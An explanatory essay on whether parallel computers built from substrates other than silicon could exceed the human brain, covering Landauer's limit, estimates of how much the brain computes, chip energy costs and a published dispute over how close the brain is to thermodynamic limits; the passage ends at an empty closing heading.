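# Can parallel computers exceed the human brain without silicon? Substrates and physical limits

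## What the question means and what sets the limits

A parallel computer splits a task among many units that work at the same time. The human brain fits that description, and so does a modern data centre, where thousands of chips share the arithmetic of a single AI system. According to the physicist Perkowitz in *The physics of novel computation*, the brain has about 86 billion neurons, which exchange signals through 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses, and it runs on about 20 watts. The brain and the data centre differ in substrate, the physical stuff that carries out the computation. Chips use silicon, while brains use living cells. Researchers have also computed with light, superconducting metal, DNA and moving mechanical parts.

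Whether parallel computers made without silicon could exceed the human brain is first a question about hardware. The standard for comparison is brain-scale computation, the rate of operations that would suffice to do what a human brain does. Estimates of that rate differ by several orders of magnitude. A machine that reached it would still need the right software to be intelligent.

### The headroom argument

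Many writers infer from the brain that far more powerful machines are possible. Call this the headroom argument. Its steps are:

1. The brain performs brain-scale computation, and it contains no silicon chips. Such computation therefore does not require them.
2. Neurons are slow by engineering standards, and a skull has room for only so many.
3. Physics permits faster signals, smaller parts and larger machines than biology uses.
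4. Parallel machines much faster or larger than a brain are therefore possible, in silicon or in something else.

The roboticist Hans Moravec contributed one part of the argument, the idea that the brain does a certain amount of computation, which a machine could match. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec answered engineers who expected chip progress to stop by pointing to the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide. Experts then gave good reasons why smaller ones would fail: the light used to draw the patterns was too coarse, each component would contain so few of its defining impurity atoms that chance variation would put most components out of specification, and heat would build up faster than anyone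 could remove it. Manufacturers overcame all of these problems. Moravec expected descendants of existing chips to bring 10^14 instructions per second to home computers before 2030. The paper also named possible successors to the ordinary transistor, including single-molecule switches that might fit a billion times more circuitry into the same volume, but the forecast did not depend on them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this history into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*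 (2005) proposes an economic mechanism, in which a stalled technology creates pressure to research the next one. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that the sixth technology will be three-dimensional molecular computing, with circuits of carbon nanotubes that switch trillions of times per second. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, Kurzweil estimated that one cubic inch of such circuitry would match the computing power of about a hundred million human brains.

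The succession of technologies is weaker evidence than the smooth curve suggests, because it contains only four transitions and the curve tracks speed per dollar, which leaves out energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that gains in energy efficiency have slowed, with operations per joule doubling every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. A sixth technology has not taken over, either. Perkowitz notes that clock frequencies, the rates at which processors step through their work, have stayed at 3 to 5 billion cycles per second since the early 2000s. Designers have found further speed mainly by running more units in parallel.

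The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared biological and electronic hardware in the book *Superintelligence* (2014); AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. Bostrom also compared how large a machine could be if a signal had to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The limit is 0.11 cubic metres with nerve fibres and 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet, with electronic processors that communicate by light. Bostrom concluded that the ultimate limits of hardware are "vastly higher than those of biological computing substrates".

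A human brain occupies about 0.0015 cubic metres, some 75 times less than the figure of 0.11 cubic metres, so by this standard signal delay did not set the brain's size. Bostrom lists the skull and the energy supply first.

The argument's first step is secure, because brains exist. But the brain is evidence only about living tissue, which grows its own wiring over years and repairs itself. It does not show that DNA in a test tube or light in a waveguide can do the same. The second step is also true, but slow parts may use less energy, and an engineer who speeds them up usually has to spend more energy on each operation. Most of the difficulty lies between the last two steps. A machine that physics permits may still be impossible to manufacture or cool, or too expensive, and any one of these problems can rule out a substrate.

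### Three meanings of "without silicon"

People use "without silicon" to mean three different things. The smallest change is to keep the transistor, an electrically controlled switch, but build it from another material such as carbon nanotubes. Engineers can then still use most of what they know about circuits, including CMOS, the transistor circuit design used in nearly all silicon chips. But the chips still need wires, which consume much of a chip's energy.

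A more radical change is to replace the electric charge that represents a 0 or a 1. In the 2014 review *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Markov lists electron spin, the polarisation of light, superconducting currents and magnetic flux as alternatives, and notes that all of them already had commercial uses. Light moves fast and heats its path very little, but Perkowitz points out that photons are difficult to store. Superconducting currents need little energy per operation, but a refrigerator uses hundreds of watts to remove one watt of heat from a circuit at 4 kelvin.

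The third meaning is a machine that is not electronic at all. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) surveys chemical reactions, fluids in narrow channels, elastic structures and living neural tissue, along with electronic and optical devices. In the non-electronic machines, a physical process can replace the explicit arithmetic of a digital chip. For example, diffusing molecules add up signals by mixing, and a spring network settles into a low-energy state that encodes the answer to an optimisation problem. Without transistors, the designer loses most of the existing methods for programming and error correction.

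Devices described as "non-silicon" often still depend on silicon. Many sit on silicon wafers, because chip factories handle wafers very well and have little equipment for anything else. Silicon photonics, which Intel demonstrated in 2013 as a replacement for copper cables between neighbouring chips, sends light through structures made by chip-industry methods. Ordinary computers also do much of the work needed to support an experimental device. Fischer and colleagues describe systems that engineers train in digital simulation before transferring the settings to the physical device, and sensing equipment that uses most of its energy to convert signals to digital form and process them. A sensible test is therefore to identify the component that performs the computation, and then to count the energy used by the whole system, including the supporting silicon.

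### Operations, energy and time

An operation is one elementary step of calculation. For numbers with a fractional part, engineers count floating-point operations (FLOP) and write FLOP/s for the number per second. Computation in neural networks consists mostly of multiply-accumulates, which count as two operations each because they multiply two numbers and then add the result to a running sum.

Operation counts are often less comparable than their precision suggests. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Specialised machines are even harder to rate. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to examine chess positions as fast as IBM's Deep Blue, but Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about 10^9, a 3,000-fold difference. The problem is especially severe for light-based processors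 and vats of DNA, because each does one type of step in enormous numbers and others badly or not at all.

Operations per joule measure energy efficiency. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second at 10^12 operations per joule draws a million watts. The brain's efficiency is harder to calculate because estimates of its operations per second differ. At 20 watts, Moravec's estimate of 10^14 gives 5 × 10^12 operations per joule, and Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 gives a hundred times more.

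Speed can mean throughput, the amount of work finished per second, or latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to end. Four processor cores can approach four times the throughput of one, but they finish a calculation no sooner if every step needs the previous result. The brain combines high throughput with long latency. Bostrom remarks that whatever it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. A thousand people have a thousand times the neurons of one person but don't count as a single faster brain, so exceeding the brain should mean more than adding throughput. The interesting machines would finish a given piece of thinking sooner, coordinate much more computation on one task, or do the same work with less energy.

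### The Landauer limit

One limit applies to every substrate. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. In *The physics of forgetting*, Plenio and Vitelli derive the amount by considering a box containing one molecule. A partition divides the box into equal halves, and the molecule's position stores one bit: left for 0, right for 1. To erase the bit, an operator must bring the molecule to the left half, whichever half it started in. The operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

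A gas of one molecule at temperature T in a volume V presses on the piston with pressure kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work of compression from the full volume V to V/2 gives

W = kT × ln(V ÷ V/2) = kT ln 2.

The box stays at constant temperature, so the molecule's average energy does not change and all the work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

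No device, whether or not it uses silicon or electrons, can erase a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy, because doing so would break the second law of thermodynamics. If someone could erase a bit using less, they could record which half of the box holds the molecule, which in principle takes no energy, and then let the molecule push a piston outwards to yield kT ln 2 of work. Erasing the record would take less energy than the work gained. Repeating the cycle would turn heat from a single reservoir into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids.

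Some physicists nonetheless object that proofs of Landauer's principle assume a particular physical model, and that a logically irreversible step need not be thermodynamically irreversible. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews these objections and later proofs that don't assume a particular model, and describes the principle as widely accepted. Experiments also support it. The apparatus in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015) holds one particle in a trap with two hollows, which stand for 0 and 1, and measures the heat that erasure releases. The same work gives a lower minimum for erasure that sometimes fails. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the bound is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which at 90 percent success is about 53 percent of the full limit.

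Several conditions govern the limit's use:

- It is a minimum for infinitely slow erasure. Any process that finishes in finite time releases more heat, as *The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (2022) explains.
- It applies to machines that reuse their memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a device can appear to beat it if someone supplies blank memory from outside and leaves the cost of preparing that memory out of the account.
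- Cooling does not evade it. At 4 kelvin the limit falls 75-fold, but even a perfect refrigerator must then spend enough work to bring the total heat released at room temperature back to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
- It concerns erasure only. Copying a bit into blank memory can in principle be free, and a reversible computer, which keeps or undoes its intermediate results, need not release this heat at each step.

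An arithmetic operation in a conventional chip involves many erasures. An AND gate, for example, receives two bits and returns a 1 only if both are 1. When it returns 0, three inputs could have produced that result, and with random inputs the gate loses 1.19 bits on average. A multiplication considered as a whole loses only a few bits, because the same product can come from different factors, as 12 can come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 6. Ordinary circuits lose much more because they also discard the intermediate results.

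Ho and colleagues turn this into an estimate for silicon. A multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, or about 300 transistors. Roughly a tenth of the transistors in a practical device switch at any step, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. Control circuitry could raise the number to 3,000. Each switch must also hold its state reliably against random thermal motion, which takes 10 to 100 times more energy than the bare minimum. (Their starting value of 4 × 10^-21 joules is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference doesn't matter within ranges this wide.) Switching alone would then permit between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule. After adding the energy lost in wires and through leaking transistors, they estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, some 200 times better than the processors of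 2023. At that ceiling, one operation would still release as much heat as 74,000 ideal erasures.

The table sets the Landauer limit beside the costs that Ho and colleagues give for conventional chips.

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K (Landauer limit) | 2.9 × 10^-21 |
| Switching one transistor, estimated minimum | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 |
| Switching one CMOS gate in current chips | 10^-16 to 10^-13 |
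| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 10^-12 to 10^-11 |

### Fundamental and practical limits

Fundamental limits alone predict little, as the gap between the first row of the table and the rest shows. Markov sorts limits into five levels: fundamental limits, such as Landauer's or the speed of light, which hold for any machine, followed by limits of materials, single devices, circuits, and whole systems with their software. Markov also separates loose limits from tight ones. A loose limit is too far from current practice to constrain it. For example, some bounds from basic physics would have let transistor numbers keep doubling for 150 or even 600 years, but industry forecasters in 2014 expected the doubling to continue for only another 10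 to 20, for technological and economic reasons.

Practical limits apply sooner, but engineers can sometimes get around them. Optical theory relates the smallest spot that light can form to its wavelength, which implies that the 193-nanometre lasers in chip factories can't make features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used those lasers to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation by distorting the mask that shapes the light so that the blurred image came out right. The optics were unchanged, but the limit had depended on an assumption about how to draw a pattern. Assessing a practical limit therefore means asking how close current machines are to it and which assumption an engineer might drop.

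Energy per operation is the obvious practical limit, and it also determines how much heat must be removed. Nearly all the electricity that enters a conventional chip leaves as heat, through a surface of a few square centimetres. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because its power density required awkward cooling. Stacking circuits in three dimensions, as the brain does, makes heat removal harder because the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that sheds it.

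The distance signals must travel limits a computer's speed, whatever it is made of. Light in a vacuum covers 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that runs at 1.83 gigahertz. Signals in real wires are slower, and Markov observes that they can no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle. A large machine must therefore do most of its work locally or wait for distant signals, which also limits how much speed it can gain from extra parallel units.

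According to the table, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as performing an operation on it. Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. In the brain, synapses both store information and apply it to passing signals, so there is no separate memory to fetch it from. A substrate with excellent switches but no good memory would have to fetch its numbers from somewhere else, probably from silicon.

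Many promising devices fail at the manufacturing stage. A chip factory places billions of transistors and their wiring on a few square centimetres with extremely few defects. One working nanotube switch in a laboratory proves that the physics is sound, but it is little evidence that a billion of them, each slightly different from its neighbours, would work together. Markov found that scale, faults and wiring often held back technologies whose individual devices looked excellent.

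The remaining limit is cost. Fischer and colleagues attribute the dominance of CMOS in AI mainly to its mature industry and to how easy it is to make and program. They do not regard other substrates as incapable in principle. But a new substrate has to earn back the cost of new factories, design tools and software while silicon keeps improving. Markov judged in 2014 that CMOS, though its progress was slowing, was still improving faster than its most viable rivals.

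## The human brain: how much it computes and how close it is to the limit

The headroom argument relies on the brain as proof that powerful parallel computing needs no silicon. The room for improvement on the brain depends on how many operations its work takes and how far the energy per operation exceeds the physical minimum. If the brain wastes most of its energy, another substrate could in principle do much more on the same 20 watts, but if it wastes little, exceeding it will take more power.

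### How the brain computes in parallel

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body, and sends the result to other neurons along a fibre called an axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms), such as sodium and potassium, different on the two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. Neuroscientists call this jump a spike.

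The spike travels down the axon to the synapses. There it can release a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next neuron, which raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is called the weight of the synapse. Weights change with experience, and in most theories of learning, the brain stores what it has learned in them.

In computing terms, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. All the synapses can act at once, and no central clock synchronizes them. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10 percent at some release sites to more than 90 percent at others.

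The brain makes up for its slow parts by working in parallel. In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) observes that the fastest axon signals travel about 10 centimetres, most of the width of a brain, in a millisecond, the shortest interval between two spikes. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds to collect a few spikes and pass on a result. A task that takes under a second therefore has room for only the hundred or so sequential steps that Bostrom remarked on, but the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel during each step.

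### Counting the operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The report looks for a sufficient number, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this with counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

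Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals that cells send one another. The method counts a process inside a cell only if it changes those signals, so it leaves out a vast amount of chemistry. Carlsmith cites rough estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that simulating the brain's protein complexes would take 10^27 FLOP/s and simulating its individual molecules would take 10^43.

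The central calculation has three steps:

1. About 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each give 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, then 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. If imitating each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Older estimates differ mainly in the firing rate, which they often assumed to be about 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy used by spikes that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. At an average of 1.8, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, partly because they pick up active cells and miss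 quiet ones.

One FLOP per spike arrival is enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications such as the gradual opening and closing of ion channels, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts as at least 40 FLOP. High precision seems unnecessary. One study of synapse sizes found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

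A model must also calculate when each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion channels behind a spike in more detail than many computational neuroscientists think necessary. Learning requires further computation. The standard training method for artificial neural networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust the weights, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, and several of the experts favoured allowing for a similar increase in the brain.

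The range could be too low or too high. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce a single detailed neuron model, and the network was so large that the same approach might need 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, not counting the arithmetic in each update. But the range could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a model might not need to represent them individually. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers stronger.

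Estimates of how much the brain computes rest on limited knowledge of what its circuits do. Researchers published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, and could not work out how it processed information, even though they could observe and alter every part of it.

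### Three other ways to estimate

Carlsmith checks the count against the computation that artificial systems need for a task some part of the brain performs. Moravec used this functional method for the retina. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes 10^9 calculations per second. The retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light, and deep networks that predict its output more accurately need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimates for the whole brain run from 10^12 to 10^20 calculations per second.

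An estimate based on the visual cortex gives a narrower range, but only because Carlsmith had to guess two of the inputs. EfficientNet-B2, a small image classifier, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times more, and that image classification uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up". Even so, this method would give a total much above 10^17 FLOP/s only if the classifier fell far short of what a tiny part of the visual cortex does.

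The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter account of the same work, gives two unchecked examples. AI Impacts treated each spike arrival as one step through a network and estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. It then multiplied that rate by 500 to 600, the number of FLOP/s that leading supercomputers provide for each step per second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves data no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s.

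The remaining method, the limit method, uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on how much it can compute. The table lists all the estimates, along with the operations per joule obtained by dividing each by 20 watts.

| Method | FLOP/s | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Functional, retina (Moravec's figure) | 10^12 to 10^15 | 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^13 |
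| Functional, retina (deep networks) | 10^16 to 10^20 | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 1.5 × 10^16 |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.5 × 10^16 |
| Communication (Christiano) | 10^14 or less | 5 × 10^12 or less |
| Limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | at most 5 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 |

Carlsmith's personal judgement is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Carlsmith also warns that the selection of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. 10^15 FLOP/s is still a reasonable working figure for brain-scale computation, but it could be off by a factor of a hundred either way.

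### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain releases its heat into the warm blood and skull around it, so even in cold weather its Landauer limit depends on body temperature, 310 kelvin. The limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × ln 2, or 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The actual maximum is lower because brain cells use perhaps 25 to 40 percent of their energy for upkeep, such as making proteins.

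Converting erasures into FLOP also requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit operation replaces two 8-bit numbers with one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves an input. At 8 bits per operation, 20 watts could power at most about 8 × 10^20 operations per second. In one survey of existing multiplier circuits, the design that erases the fewest bits erases about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. That lowers the limit to 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second.

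The brain may not compute like a digital multiplier, and reversible methods would need far fewer erasures. A true ceiling also requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP can stand in for such an operation. Carlsmith asked several physicists and computer scientists about this. Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan expected both assumptions to hold. Riedel noted that a person who decides whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right has discarded nearly all the information about the trillions of photons that reached the eye. Kaplan said that computers rarely do much with a bit before they erase it. Christiano was less sure, because evolution might have relied on reversible steps from the start. Michael Frank, who designs reversible computers, thought that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible, but saw no sign that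 biology does anything like reversible engineering.

The energy of a spike supports Riedel and Kaplan. A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each of which releases about 25 kT. The spike therefore uses 6 × 10^10 kT, or 2.6 × 10^-10 joules, to send roughly one bit. Divided among the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses the spike reaches, that is still 9 million to 90 million times the Landauer limit per synapse. A brain whose signals use this much energy would save almost none of it by avoiding erasures.

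Living cells can operate much closer to the Landauer limit when they work with single molecules than when neurons spike. The machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the limit for each amino acid it adds, according to a 2017 analysis by Kempes and colleagues. Spikes therefore use so much energy because neurons signal by moving very large numbers of ions across membranes, not because living matter is inherently that wasteful.

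### A calculation that puts the brain at the limit

Ma and Guo (2025) reach a very different result in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, concluding that the brain spends only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum on its computing, an efficiency of 79 percent. If they were right, no irreversible machine could do much more of the same computing on the same energy.

Their calculation begins with memory. They model the brain as clusters of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes, and estimate a total capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They then assume that the brain works through this entire memory every 50 milliseconds. Counting one operation for every three 64-bit numbers gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If each operation erases 128 bits, the minimum power is

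6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 = 2.37 watts.

Ma and Guo compare this with the roughly 3 watts that they say the brain uses for computing and communication.

The answer depends mainly on the memory estimate, which assumes a timing precision that no neuron could achieve. In the model, two spikes count as different signals if their timing differs by one Planck time, 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds, which Ma and Guo call the physical limit of time. A single spike within a 20-millisecond window could then carry 138 bits, but it carries only about 4 bits if the receiving neuron can tell spikes apart only to the nearest millisecond.

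They then arrange the clusters in four nested layers, which multiplies the capacity by about 900. Without the nesting, their conservative estimate of capacity is 8,240 trillion bytes. The same formulas then give a minimum power of 2.6 milliwatts, and the brain would use about 1,150 times that. If capacity is instead estimated from the measured variety of synapse strengths, it is 59 to 590 trillion bytes, and the brain would use 16,000 to 160,000 times the minimum.

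Ma and Guo also estimate the brain's speed from its spikes, at up to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But they assume that every neuron fires 2,000 times per second, which is thousands of times faster than the brain's energy supply allows. The closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 watts is not good support for their model, although they treat it as support. The calculated minimum is proportional to the assumed memory, so a different number of layers would have produced a different match or none.

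### Operations per joule

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, makes a more conventional estimate. It multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by a mean rate of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 50 trillion FLOP per joule, slightly above that range, because it allows more than one FLOP for each spike.

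Silicon has already reached this level for simple arithmetic. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed that figure. The review also compares energy per word. A person speaks about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. The language models in the comparison used less on Nvidia's data-centre chips, because serving many requests at once spreads the energy of reading the model's parameters from memory over many users. The brain is efficient even though it handles one conversation at a time, because its parameters sit in the synapses that use them.

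The brain's 20 watts power much more than arithmetic. Lennie estimates that 28 percent of the cortex's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons, 13 percent goes to spikes, which carry signals from place to place, and another 13 percent pumps back the ions that spikes let through. Harris and Attwell estimate that spikes use 17 percent of the energy of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the synapses. A device that could hold its state without constant pumping would avoid one of the largest of these uses of energy.

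### The dispute over spare room

People who forecast the effects of AI have argued publicly about how much better than a brain a machine could be. According to Cannell, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of thermodynamic efficiency. If so, hardware could keep improving long after it matched the brain, and a sudden leap in AI capability would be easier to imagine. Cannell argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size. An online reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, challenges the physics in each step of his argument.

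**Reliable bits.** The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Cannell points out that a bit held by so little energy is useless, because thermal motion flips it almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1 percent. A chip with 10^10 transistors that each switch 10^9 times per second makes 10^25 switches in under two weeks. For nearly all of them to succeed, each switch needs about 1 eV, or fifty times the Landauer limit.

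According to the reply, a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine need not lose that energy. A circuit can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit, and only the Landauer limit has to leave as heat. This is correct, because the walls of the one-molecule box described earlier can be as strong as one likes without adding to the heat of erasure. But ordinary chips and neurons do not recover the energy. They let charge run down to a lower voltage and then use more energy to restore it.

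Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about 1 nanometre long, roughly the quantum-mechanical size of an electron at these energies, and assumes that sending a bit uses one bit energy per segment. This gives about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, or 10 femtojoules at a tenth of a volt with heavy error correction. The energy use of real wires on chips falls in this range. For all the axons and dendrites in a brain, the same rule gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

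The reply points out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever set it in motion could recover the energy by slowing it down. Ordinary Ethernet cables also use less energy than Cannell's figure. A cable that carries 10 billion bits per second each way over 100 metres needs 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The signal travels along the cable as a wave and does not have to charge each segment separately. Such cables are far too thick to wire a chip or a brain, so Cannell's rule is still a fair description of very thin wires, though it is not a law of thermodynamics.

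**Analog synapses.** A synapse represents a quantity by the number of ions that cross the membrane, which fluctuates randomly by about the square root of that number. Distinguishing 256 levels (8-bit precision) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. At 0.1 eV per ion, this takes about 6,500 eV, or 10^-15 joules. Cannell calculates that all the synapses in the brain use 0.1 to 1 watt, and notes that estimates of the number of ions in a real synaptic event are similar to the number calculated here.

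The choice of 8 bits matters a great deal because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of ions. At 5 bits, close to what researchers have measured, the number of ions falls 64-fold. Cannell answers that synapses vary in precision, and that the few precise ones dominate the total.

The reply objects that multiplication need not be analog. Erasing two 8-bit inputs takes at least 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than 6,500 eV. That figure is too low for a digital circuit because it leaves out the intermediate results, but even with the 512 erasures of an efficient multiplier, the minimum is only about 10 eV. However, this comparison assumes that erasing a bit takes no more energy than the Landauer limit. A practical 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and if each switched once at Cannell's 1 eV, the total would be 3,000 eV before counting any wires. The argument that analog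 synapses are near-optimal therefore depends on the earlier claim about reliable bits.

The size of the gap depends almost entirely on which minimum one accepts. At 20 watts and 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second, the brain uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-12 joules per arrival. The table shows this energy divided by three possible minimums.

| Assumed minimum for one spike arrival | Energy in joules | How far the brain is above it |
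|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 | 7 million to 700 million times |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, 512 erasures | 1.5 × 10^-18 | 13,000 to 1.3 million times |
| Cannell's 8-bit analog multiplication | 10^-15 | 20 to 2,000 times |

Yudkowsky's estimate of a gap of six orders of magnitude is consistent with a minimum energy based on the Landauer limit. Cannell gets a smaller gap than the one in the table's bottom row because he assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts, uses a high rate of synaptic operations, and includes the energy needed for wires in the minimum.

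In the comments on the reply, Cannell said the claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. Reversible machines could eventually be more efficient, but Cannell saw little sign that they would become practical soon. When another commenter said the wording had misled readers, Cannell agreed that it should be changed to "limits for conventional computation".

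Even this narrower claim looks somewhat too strong. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for conventional silicon, 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, is 130 to 1,300 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure for the brain. The comparison is rough, because the brain also uses its 20 watts for memory and for keeping cells alive. But four bits is close to the measured precision of a synapse, so counting four-bit operations does not obviously favour the chip. On this evidence, a conventional machine might beat the brain's efficiency by two or three orders of magnitude, and physics alone would permit at least four.

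### More power instead of more efficiency

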